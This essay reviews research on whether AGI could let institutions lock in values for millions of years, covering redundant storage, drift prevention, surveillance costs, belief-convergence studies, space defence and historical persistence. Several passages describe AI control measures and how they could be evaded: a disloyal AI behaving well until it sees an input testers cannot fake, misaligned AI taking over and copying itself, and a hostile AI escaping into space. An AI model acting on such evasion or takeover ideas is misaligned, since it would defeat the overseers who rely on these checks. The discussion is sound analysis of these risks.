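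Finnveden proposed keeping backups at five sites around the world and replacing any failed backup within a day. Even if each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, the chance that at least one was working at every moment for a billion years would be about 99.96%. Together, the two kinds of redundancy require 25 times as much storage. Trammell wondered whether this burden would weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others. Finnveden thought it would be a serious handicap if the civilisation protected all its data this way, but a minor one if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

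Errors also aren't independent when all the copies share a flaw from the start. Five perfect copies of a mind that reasons badly about some subject will all reason badly about it, so a vote among them won't reveal the problem. Error correction preserves what the founders stored, including any mistakes.

### Building systems that carry them out

Human officials have ambitions of their own, so institutions that rely on them always risk disloyalty. An institution with AGI could give every essential job to AI systems instead. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require these systems to be at least as good at pursuing the institution's goal as an exceptionally competent and motivated human. The systems can make accidental errors but must never try to undermine the institution. An institution with backups of everything important can recover from accidents.

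Nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI systems that reliably meet this standard. But lock-in requires only an easier form of alignment than the one most AI researchers worry about. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. The systems could also be slower and more expensive than unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could stop anyone from using the alternatives. Its engineers could spend years studying a single system's internal workings before relying on it.

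The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly either. Founders who expect each human generation to pass on their values imperfectly might prefer to transfer them once, with slight errors, to an AGI that never has to pass them on again. An AI system enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge some borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

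A weakness of this argument is that it assumes the institution is already dominant. Before that, its founders might have to compete with rivals building AI as fast as they can, and would then face the harder form of alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that if AGI spreads before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. In that case, they expect misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world.

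Michael Plant, another commenter in the online discussion, saw a tension between worrying that aligned AI will lock in bad values and worrying that nobody can align AI at all. Finnveden replied that even very pessimistic researchers tend to think alignment is possible in principle. He quoted Yudkowsky, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky fears that they will have to succeed at the first critical attempt, without the textbook. Finnveden's reply seems right, because someone can consistently believe that engineers could align AI given a century but won't have that long.

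*AGI and Lock-in* doesn't discuss whether misaligned AI systems could build stable institutions of their own after a takeover. Redundant storage would work as well for their goals as for human ones. These systems might have trouble aligning new systems with their goals if nobody had solved alignment by then, but they could avoid much of this problem by copying themselves.

### Keeping the goals from drifting

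Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program as written, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its own goals, as a mind that learns might. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and exposure to new arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people probably change in these ways because it helped their ancestors survive, so AI developers who understood how goals form could leave out much of this tendency.

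If an AGI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, an institution could preserve them by protecting the file. Finnveden agreed in the online discussion that the paper's analysis of drift would then be mostly irrelevant. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and an AGI's might be too, in which case new experience could shift its goals without anyone editing them.

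The simplest protection is to reset each system often to a state that the institution has already tested. An AI that inspects cargo could start afresh every morning, since it doesn't need to remember yesterday's ships. An AI working as an engineer on a long project needs its memory, so copies of it with less exposure to the subject would supervise it and approve each new design. The supervisors might not understand every choice the engineer made, but they could still block anything catastrophic.

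For unfamiliar or important decisions, the institution could start up the original mind and ask it to judge. It would have had no time to drift, but it would need a briefing, and a slanted one could bias its judgement. The institution could therefore start up many copies, give each the evidence in a different order and let them argue about how to brief further copies. If the verdict depended on the order, they would know that something irrelevant was influencing it.

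Voting also protects against random drift. If a few copies of a system change their goals in different ways, the unchanged majority can outvote them. But voting helps only while most copies are still sound. If each of five copies has a 60% chance of making the wrong choice between two options, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies to check whether they were still loyal. A disloyal system could try to behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody had yet factorised. The institution could guard against this by supervising a system whenever such an input appeared. It could also examine the system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that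 an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

Some of these methods would be cruel if anyone used them on human minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility that they would also be cruel to AI systems, but point out that an unscrupulous ruler might use them anyway.

The most drastic way to protect a set of values is to stop inquiry. An institution could forbid its AI systems to think about any philosophical question that might change its values, and prevent everyone else from doing so too. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would discover the incoherence. An institution that feared every unfamiliar dilemma could also halt technology and social change. If it did so before it could leave Earth, the ageing Sun would eventually destroy it.

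### New evidence, shifting concepts and random choices

One objection is that learning can change what a goal requires, so nobody can say whether an AI has drifted from its goal or correctly applied it to new facts. Suppose the founders told an AGI to honour a religion, and archaeologists later proved that the religion's central text was a forgery. If the AGI then stopped honouring the religion, it might be betraying the founders or doing what they would have wanted.

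Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose some tests of drift for such cases. An AI has probably drifted if its new aims plainly contradict a clear statement of the old ones. It has also probably drifted if an earlier version, given an accurate summary of the current version's aims or reasoning, is confident that the current version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken.

These tests favour past values. A copy of James Madison's mind from 1787, hearing that the United States had abolished slavery and given women the vote, might have concluded that its successors had gone wrong. An institution that deferred to this copy would preserve Madison's moral errors along with his values. This is a serious reason not to want lock-in of this form, though it is not an objection to the claim that lock-in is feasible.

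A related objection is that people state goals using concepts such as "citizen" or "death", and the goals become unclear if those concepts stop fitting the world. Suppose a constitution guarantees each citizen one vote, and citizens become able to make a thousand copies of themselves in software. The people interpreting the constitution would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote, the copies share one, or the copies are not citizens. The founders may have had no view on this, so there might be no original intention to recover.

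A central group of judges could settle such cases, and all the institution's other AI systems could follow its rulings. This would prevent factions from forming around rival interpretations, but each ruling would add something the founders hadn't decided. After a million years of rulings, the institution might be very different from what they intended, even if it had followed the proper procedure every time. It could limit this drift by preventing puzzling cases from arising, for example by banning copies of citizens. Where it couldn't avoid a decision, it could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best. To achieve precise lock-in despite concept shift, the institution would therefore have to keep the world simple enough for its old concepts to apply.

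Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the online discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and that manufactures matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for a design that is twice as efficient. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Consulting more copies wouldn't necessarily help, because they might all accept the argument. Wei Dai also doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every such argument.

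Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open problem for any civilisation that wanted to keep thinking about its values. He thought a civilisation could avoid it by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology and none doing anything that resembled ethics, but he said this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai questioned whether a civilisation could even stop doing philosophy while its technology advanced, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

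The strongest objection to the claim that institutions could prevent drift seems to be that their AI systems could share a flaw. Redundancy works because different copies make different mistakes, but near-identical minds, which are easy to check against one another, are also likely to make the same mistakes. An institution could use AI systems of several designs, but they would be more likely to disagree about what the goal meant. Complete stagnation would avoid this dilemma, but only while the institution could survive without learning anything new.

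Institutions that studied philosophy seriously might instead end up behaving alike, whatever values they started with. This could happen because some moral views are correct, or because good reasoning tends towards the same conclusions for some other reason. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their claim about stabilising many different values would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

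A different objection is that even a rational agent has reason to act partly at random. An inspector who visits factories on a fixed schedule will catch few offenders, so a good inspector visits at unpredictable times. If the AI systems that enforce a constitution also behave unpredictably, it may seem impossible to know that the constitution will still be in force in a million years.

An agent can randomize its methods while keeping its goals fixed. An inspector, for example, can take a different route each day without changing the purpose of the visits. Randomness would threaten lock-in only if it affected whether the institution kept its goals. Even a one-in-a-million chance each year of abandoning them would make abandonment more likely than not within a million years. An institution trying to last would therefore not leave that choice to chance, and it is hard to see why rationality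 would require otherwise.

A version of the objection based on chaos is stronger. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the details. In a reply about chaos theory, Finnveden observed that whether a mathematical model fits a real system is an empirical question and can't be proved in advance. A learning mind might turn out to be chaotic in this sense. That alone wouldn't make its goals unstable, since a heating system can hold a house at 20 degrees through years of unpredictable weather. But the institution would have to keep correcting its AI systems for as long as it lasted.

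### Surviving disasters, rebels and rivals

Natural disasters pose little danger to an institution with copies of everything important around the world, because only a global disaster could destroy it, and these are rare. Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an AI civilisation to be hardier than a human one. Germs can't infect software, and asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing the plants that people and animals need. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Complex life on Earth has perhaps one or two billion years left, so an institution would have to move some of its systems to other stars to last longer than that.

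Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police officers change sides or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did all of an institution's essential work, including the fighting, no human strike or mutiny could bring it down. People would have to attack it directly, and it could watch them to prevent this.

In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips that together could do roughly as many operations per second as a human brain, or more. Using them to watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and after a hundredfold fall the cost would be under $900. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from arming against it and from escaping into space to start their own civilisation. If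 some ideas could corrupt its AI systems, it might also have to stop those ideas from spreading.

They are less certain about cybersecurity. An institution that runs everything with similar AI systems might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do only local damage in a more divided world. Here too, an attacker who found a flaw shared by every copy could use it everywhere.

An institution could resist every violent challenge and still let citizens change its laws by voting. The AGI enforcing MacAskill's constitution might protect elections as reliably as it would protect a dictator. Much would depend on whether the founders included a procedure for amending the constitution.

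Founders wouldn't have to achieve all this at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years and uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the government would pass a million years in its 17th. Something could go wrong at each transition, but a 1% risk of losing power in each period would still leave about an 84% chance of surviving all 17. The hard part is keeping the risk per period low as the periods get so much longer.

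The argument is weaker when the institution has foreign rivals, because it assumes the institution already dominates the world. In the online discussion, Finnveden agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in. But he thought there was a real chance that the powers would agree on a stable compromise institution, or that each would become stable separately because defence was so much easier than attack.

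AI could make such a compromise easier to enforce. States often avoid agreements that would benefit both sides because each fears that the other will break the deal once it is stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold their compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes a similar arrangement between two countries, in which every police and military AI on both sides has upholding the treaty among its goals. If either government ordered these AIs to break the treaty, they would refuse.

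Both countries would need a way to verify that the AI systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its internal structure. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared systems, because a secret data centre and a hidden factory for military robots could undermine the treaty. If they could do this, both sides might welcome the treaty as a way to avoid war. The two governments could give it an expiry date.

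Alien civilisations are the one kind of rival that no institution on Earth could suppress in advance. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of MacAskill's earlier work, argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think first contact is probably billions of years away. Aliens might be stronger, but the institution could still keep its territory if defence had a large enough advantage over attack. Hanson's point counts against permanent lock-in but hardly affects lock-in lasting millions of years. Hanson also doubts that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. This is a more immediate challenge because it concerns whether a dominant institution would arise at all.

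### How confident are the authors?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. They are less certain that AI systems would carry out an institution's goals without drifting. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

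Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and so some new technology. Over such periods, aliens might also intervene, as might unknown physical events, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society stable for a trillion years is probably possible. They are more confident in the weaker claim that there is at least a 20% chance it is possible.

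These are probabilities that such a society could exist, and the chance that one will exist may be far lower. If there were a 20% chance that a trillion-year society was possible, and a 10% chance that anyone would build one if they could, the chance that one would be built would be 2%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss people's motives only briefly. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they later changed their minds.

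Wei Dai argued in the online discussion that knowing lock-in is feasible tells us little unless we also know what it would sacrifice. If the only way to lock in a set of values would waste 99% of the universe's potential, that fact would matter far more than whether lock-in was technologically possible. The sacrifice would probably depend heavily on the goal. A ban on a few weapons might leave nearly everything else free to change, but an institution that stopped all philosophy and technology to protect a detailed ideology would give up most of what people hope to gain from AI. Yet this stagnant form of lock-in is the easiest to defend as feasible.

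## What could fix the long-run future without a plan to do so?

The long-run future could become fixed even if almost nobody wants to build an institution whose goals can never change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill observes that societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, children don't inherit their parents' values, inventions upset the balance of power and outsiders interfere. New technology could remove each of these causes, and people might adopt it for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to live longer. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

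MacAskill expects AGI to speed up research so much that many of these technologies would arrive within a few years or decades. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that such an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years.

### Longer lives

Death limits how long anyone can hold power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer or training an AGI to closely imitate his personality. The digital Stalin wouldn't age, and he could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. Medicine that stopped ageing would also keep a ruler alive, but it wouldn't let him copy himself.

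Longer lives would also give rulers a stronger motive to hold on to power, because a ruler who expected to live for a thousand years would have a selfish reason to want the regime to last that long. A ruler who expects to die in 20 years would want that only if they cared about what happens after their death.

A cure for ageing could fix a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress might work similarly. If the cure had arrived in 1800, many defenders of slavery might still be voting today, though they would have taken it only to stay alive.

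For the effect to last, people would have to keep both their positions and their opinions. Term limits can remove officials who never die, and ten thousand years of experience might change a person's mind more than eighty would. Stalin's copies might also quarrel, since each would remember being the supreme ruler.

A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers had conflicting values. The rulers might fight until some had wiped out the others, so natural selection would continue among them, favoring values that helped their holders win. Immortality would therefore do much less to fix the long-run future if rulers were at war than if there were a single ruler or secure borders.

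### Successors with chosen values

Parents try to pass on their values and often fail. MacAskill expects that the vast majority of future beings will be AI systems and that their makers will choose their preferences. He thinks people could probably learn to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator who knew that every citizen had been built to be loyal wouldn't need to watch them.

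The same technology could entrench the moral views of a free society. If parents in 1950 had been able to choose their children's opinions about homosexuality, most would probably have chosen the opinions that seemed decent at the time. The next generation would then have contained few people inclined to question those opinions, even though nobody had decided that they should last for ever.

This effect would last only if the successors made similar choices for their own successors, and copying errors could add up. If each generation kept 99% of the previous generation's values, only about 37% would remain after 100 generations. Longer lives would slow this loss, because fewer generations would pass in a given period.

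Society could avoid this form of entrenchment by leaving new minds free to reach their own moral views. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on this. But parents and companies would have to accept that the minds they create might reject their values, and many might prefer not to take that risk.

### Editing one's own mind

People can already change their preferences, but only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. A person who existed as software could do it far more precisely, because their beliefs and preferences would be stored in code that someone could edit. MacAskill thinks advances in neuroscience might eventually allow similar changes to biological brains.

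One of his examples is a religious zealot who chooses to be completely certain that their religion is true. Complete certainty differs from very strong belief because no evidence can rationally reduce it. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a claim, then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is false. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, their confidence should fall to about 9%. Under the same rule, someone who started at 100% should stay there.

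People might make such edits for social reasons. A member of a political party could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable, and members who refused to do the same might then look half-hearted. MacAskill also expects that communities could press their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views the community regards as racist or communist. People who only wanted to fit in could thus preserve moral views that might otherwise have lasted a decade.

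Even reversible edits to what a person wants could have lasting effects, because each edit affects which edits they want next. MacAskill worries mainly about cases where the people who edit themselves also hold power for an extremely long time. If they died or lost power, others could still take society in a different direction.

### Beliefs that pass between people and AI

Self-editing is speculative, but a weaker kind of entrenchment may already be happening. Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate their answers. People then pick up ideas from the models, and later models learn from those people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop can lead a population to settle on false beliefs and lose the alternatives.

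In one mathematical model, an AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps receiving noisy measurements of it and tells the AI their current estimate and confidence. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice.

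The AI gives the stated confidence of each of *N* − 1 people a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. Each trip around the loop multiplies the AI's confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors persist. If it is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1, so slightly more trust would cause lock-in.

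The result shows only that the group will almost certainly not settle on exactly the right number, and the error could be small. The model also assumes that the AI has no evidence of its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data would work against lock-in, but leave open whether these would outweigh the forces that cause it. They also note that people may trust an AI less when it speaks for a larger group.

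They then simulated the loop in ordinary language, using the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their own after consulting it. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9.

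The simulated people may have converged because they were language models, and real people might not behave this way. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models playing people tended to seek consensus by default, and in which just seeing one another's answers made their own less diverse. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with AI agents that had the same information and a profile of the person each was imitating. The agents were poor substitutes.

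Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity by how closely related they were, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion. If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, diversity should have fallen over time, and the trend should have turned downwards whenever a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

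On the main measure, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes that the researchers could test, although one of these results was inconsistent across measures. Among the most active 1% of users, whom the researchers tracked individually, all six measures of diversity fell with version updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Those two were each about 0.1 units per update. The reported variances suggest that a unit is roughly one standard deviation, so the effect was small.

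Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. The concepts in someone's messages are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who uses ChatGPT only for tax advice may hold unusual views about religion. A year of data can't show that any loss of diversity is permanent.

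In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with language models moved people's views by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a 0-to-10 scale. The changes resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue together. But the spread of opinion grew slightly after the AI conversations, while it shrank in the polls. This is evidence against the simple claim that talking to AI makes everyone agree.

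By contrast, Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which ChatGPT helped individuals produce stronger ideas but made a group's ideas more alike. The two findings are compatible, because people could brainstorm in similar ways and still disagree about politics.

Involving people may help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of humans and AIs balanced diversity and creativity better. Another risk exists even if an AI is never retrained. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that rewrites the messages people send each other. A slight bias in its rewriting can grow as people exchange messages and form opinions.

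None of this shows that beliefs are becoming fixed for centuries. Schools, rival AI companies and new discoveries could all break the loop. But even a temporary convergence could have permanent effects. If most people shared a mistaken belief when they first became able to design their successors, they might build that belief into them.

### The end of invention

New technology has often weakened the powerful, but technological maturity would end such upheavals. MacAskill expects the pace of disruption to slow well before then, as people run out of unexplored possibilities. Better forecasting would also help leaders to manage floods, droughts and disease, and to avoid mistakes that would lose them power.

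Technological maturity would help whoever held power when there was nothing left to invent, whatever their system of government, because no rival could surprise them with a new weapon. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the far future in this way, though they could never have imagined it. This would happen if the United States built superintelligence first and based AI-enforced institutions on the founders' liberal values, which have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years.

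Technological maturity could help fix the long-run future only if the number of important inventions is limited and civilisation finds nearly all of them, and nobody knows whether either condition will hold. Societies also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. The Roman Republic, for example, became an empire through political rivalry and civil war. Technological maturity would make change less likely, but stopping it would depend largely on other mechanisms.

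### Who gets the stars

Competition between groups is another source of change, and space settlement could end much of it. MacAskill argues that if star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some owners might sell or give their systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. Settlers could bring this about without planning for the far future, simply by claiming systems and defending them.

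The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space. The podcaster Rob Wiblin presented the piece in March 2026. He imagines a war between two civilisations that have nothing useful left to invent and control neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart.

The attacker could fire a laser, which would arrive without warning. By Wiblin's figures, it could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see the target where it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat that kept changing course at random could be almost anywhere.

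A missile could steer towards a moving target, but at 90% of the speed of light it would give the defender up to about 250,000 years of warning. A small push from a laser would be enough to make it miss, and would take far less energy than the attacker had spent on launching it.

Invasion ships would have to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that a nuclear fission rocket would need a launch mass of about 31 tonnes to slow a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light. At that ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would need a launch mass of about a billion tonnes.

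This argument supports permanent ownership of galaxies much better than permanent ownership of star systems, which MacAskill's example requires. Stars and planets are easy to hit, so Wiblin's defender survives by taking its stars apart and living in billions of moving habitats. Neighbouring stars are also only a few light years apart. A defender would have about five months of warning before a missile arrived from four light years away at 90% of the speed of light.

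Wiblin's audience also objected that an attacker with a billion-year head start might overwhelm the defences by sheer numbers, and that undiscovered physics might allow weapons nobody can now foresee. Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique, alleges an enormous error in his treatment of how laser beams spread, but says his main conclusion may still hold.

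Attackers may have the advantage while space settlement is just beginning. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving equipment and in tracking objects give attackers the advantage in today's military competition in space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how a hostile AI that escaped into space could build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large meteorite towards the planet. Defenders who had stayed on Earth might have no way to respond.

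The future could still become fixed even if attackers had an early advantage. One group might defeat all its rivals near Earth, then spread so far that nobody could dislodge it. Defence dominance would then preserve that group's position instead of a balance among many owners.

If early claims did hold, each country's share of the star systems would depend heavily on how they were allocated. Suppose one country has 60% of the world's capacity to launch spacecraft, 30% of its wealth and 10% of its people. It might get about 60% of the star systems under a first-come rule and about 30% if governments auctioned them. It would get 10% if every person received an equal share. MacAskill warns that even a principled formal allocation could turn out badly if its principles were mistaken. Countries would also have to agree on the allocation before the launches, because settlers would be hard to evict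 once they had learned to defend their system.

How soon they would have to agree depends partly on how much energy settlement requires. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If the work started with one square kilometre of solar panels and each batch of collectors powered the construction of more, this would take about 31 years. The table shows how long the swarm would then take to collect enough energy for the launches.

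| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

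The shorter times depend on a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and build an entire industry from it. Nobody knows how to make one. Armstrong and Sandberg think it is possible, partly because an acorn of about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. Armstrong and Sandberg expected people to develop self-replicating machines and AI over the next few millennia, so their estimates show only that energy needn't cause a long delay. MacAskill's view that settlement could begin surprisingly soon also depends on AI greatly speeding up the invention of such machines.

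A quick launch wouldn't settle ownership immediately either. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so a rival probe travelling at 99% of light speed could launch more than two million years later and still arrive first. For a star ten light years away, the slower probe would need a head start of about ten years to arrive first. A first-come rule would therefore favour the first group to launch probes at close to the speed of light, even if others had launched slower probes earlier.

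## Would these arrangements last, or would their effects fade?

A claim to a star system, or a regime of immortal rulers, would shape the long-run future only if its effects lasted. Many people who care about the far future doubt that such effects would last, and MacAskill wrote his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence in response to these doubts.

Some object that the effects of what people do now will eventually "wash out". MacAskill defines the phrase in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. An action's effects wash out by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good the world is at any time after that date. People who raise this objection often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who wants to help the far future should work on keeping humanity alive, since nobody can predictably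 make the survivors' future better.

The objection is that nobody can now predict whether today's choices will make the distant future better or worse. Someone who accepts it can still agree that those choices will affect who is alive in a million years.

The effects of these arrangements could fade for two reasons. History might never settle, so that later accidents swamp earlier ones, or it might settle in the same place whatever anyone does now. As examples of the second, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that natural selection could push all intelligent life towards reproducing as much as it can, or that moral reflection could lead everyone to the same goal. In either case the future would be very stable, but early choices would hardly matter. Showing that a society could last for millions of years therefore addresses only the first reason.

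### The historical record

Regimes that set out to last have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Values change too. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people now eagerly change their values about work, family, death and international relations. He says these changes usually end a fight between factions, and the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He also thinks values change much faster than they used to, which suggests that the present rate isn't fixed.

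MacAskill disagrees with the claim that almost nothing in the past has had lasting effects of the relevant kind, though he grants it for the sake of argument. Species that people wiped out are still gone, and some information survives only because someone preserved it. Before the industrial revolution, an early invention could make every later generation richer than it would otherwise have been. These effects have lasted so far, though the benefit of early inventions might fade at technological maturity, when a civilisation that started late would have caught up.

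Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past institutions last. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) studies the mita, a system of forced mining labour that operated in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It compares places on either side of the boundary of the area that had to supply workers. Household consumption today is about 25% lower in districts that were subject to the mita, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common. A Spanish version of the study, *Los efectos persistentes de la mita minera en el Perú* (2011), traces the effect through land ownership and public services.

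Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, question whether studies like this one can establish what they claim. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so two unrelated variables can easily correlate across a map. Conley and Kelly simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" one. They generated the two sets of values independently but made nearby towns similar. A common statistical test that ignores this similarity found a significant relationship in 38% of such simulations, when it should have found one in about 5%.

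Conley and Kelly then re-analysed one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals, allowing for broad geographical patterns and for the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. Only two results were significant at the 5% level, and another two at the 10% level. If none of the 30 effects were real, we would still expect one or two results to reach the 5% level by chance. The *p*-value for Dell's study was 0.19, so a result at least this strong would occur about 19% of the time if the mita had no lasting effect.

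They stress that this doesn't show the effects are absent, because the data may be too weak to reveal them. Other results in the same studies may hold up better. Resolving the dispute would also provide only limited evidence about the far future. If Dell is right, the mita's effects have lasted about two centuries since it ended, which is one five-thousandth of a million years. Otherwise, they may have faded because colonial officials had no way to make them last, but rulers with AGI might have one. It is more useful to ask why past arrangements broke down and whether the same causes would still operate.

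### Which causes of change would AI remove?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons why governments have failed to last: rebellion, ageing and death, new technology, and foreign intervention. They don't claim the list is complete.

AI could do most to prevent rebellion, since loyal AI soldiers and police wouldn't change sides. Some rebellions succeed even when the government's supporters resist with determination, but this would be implausible if the government were strong enough. Both points assume the AI systems stay loyal, which depends on technical methods for preventing drift.

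AI could also end ageing, or make it irrelevant by ruling in place of people, but it isn't clear how much difference this would make. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

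These findings are compatible. If most dictators lose power long before old age, a cure for ageing wouldn't help them much. Succession matters most in regimes secure enough for the leader to die in office. An ageless ruler with a 10% chance of being overthrown each year would last about ten years on average, so ageing would have made little difference. If the yearly chance fell to 0.1%, the average would rise to about a thousand years, and ageing would have cut the reign short by centuries. Sandberg's estimate therefore gives little information about rulers whom AI had already protected from coups and revolts.

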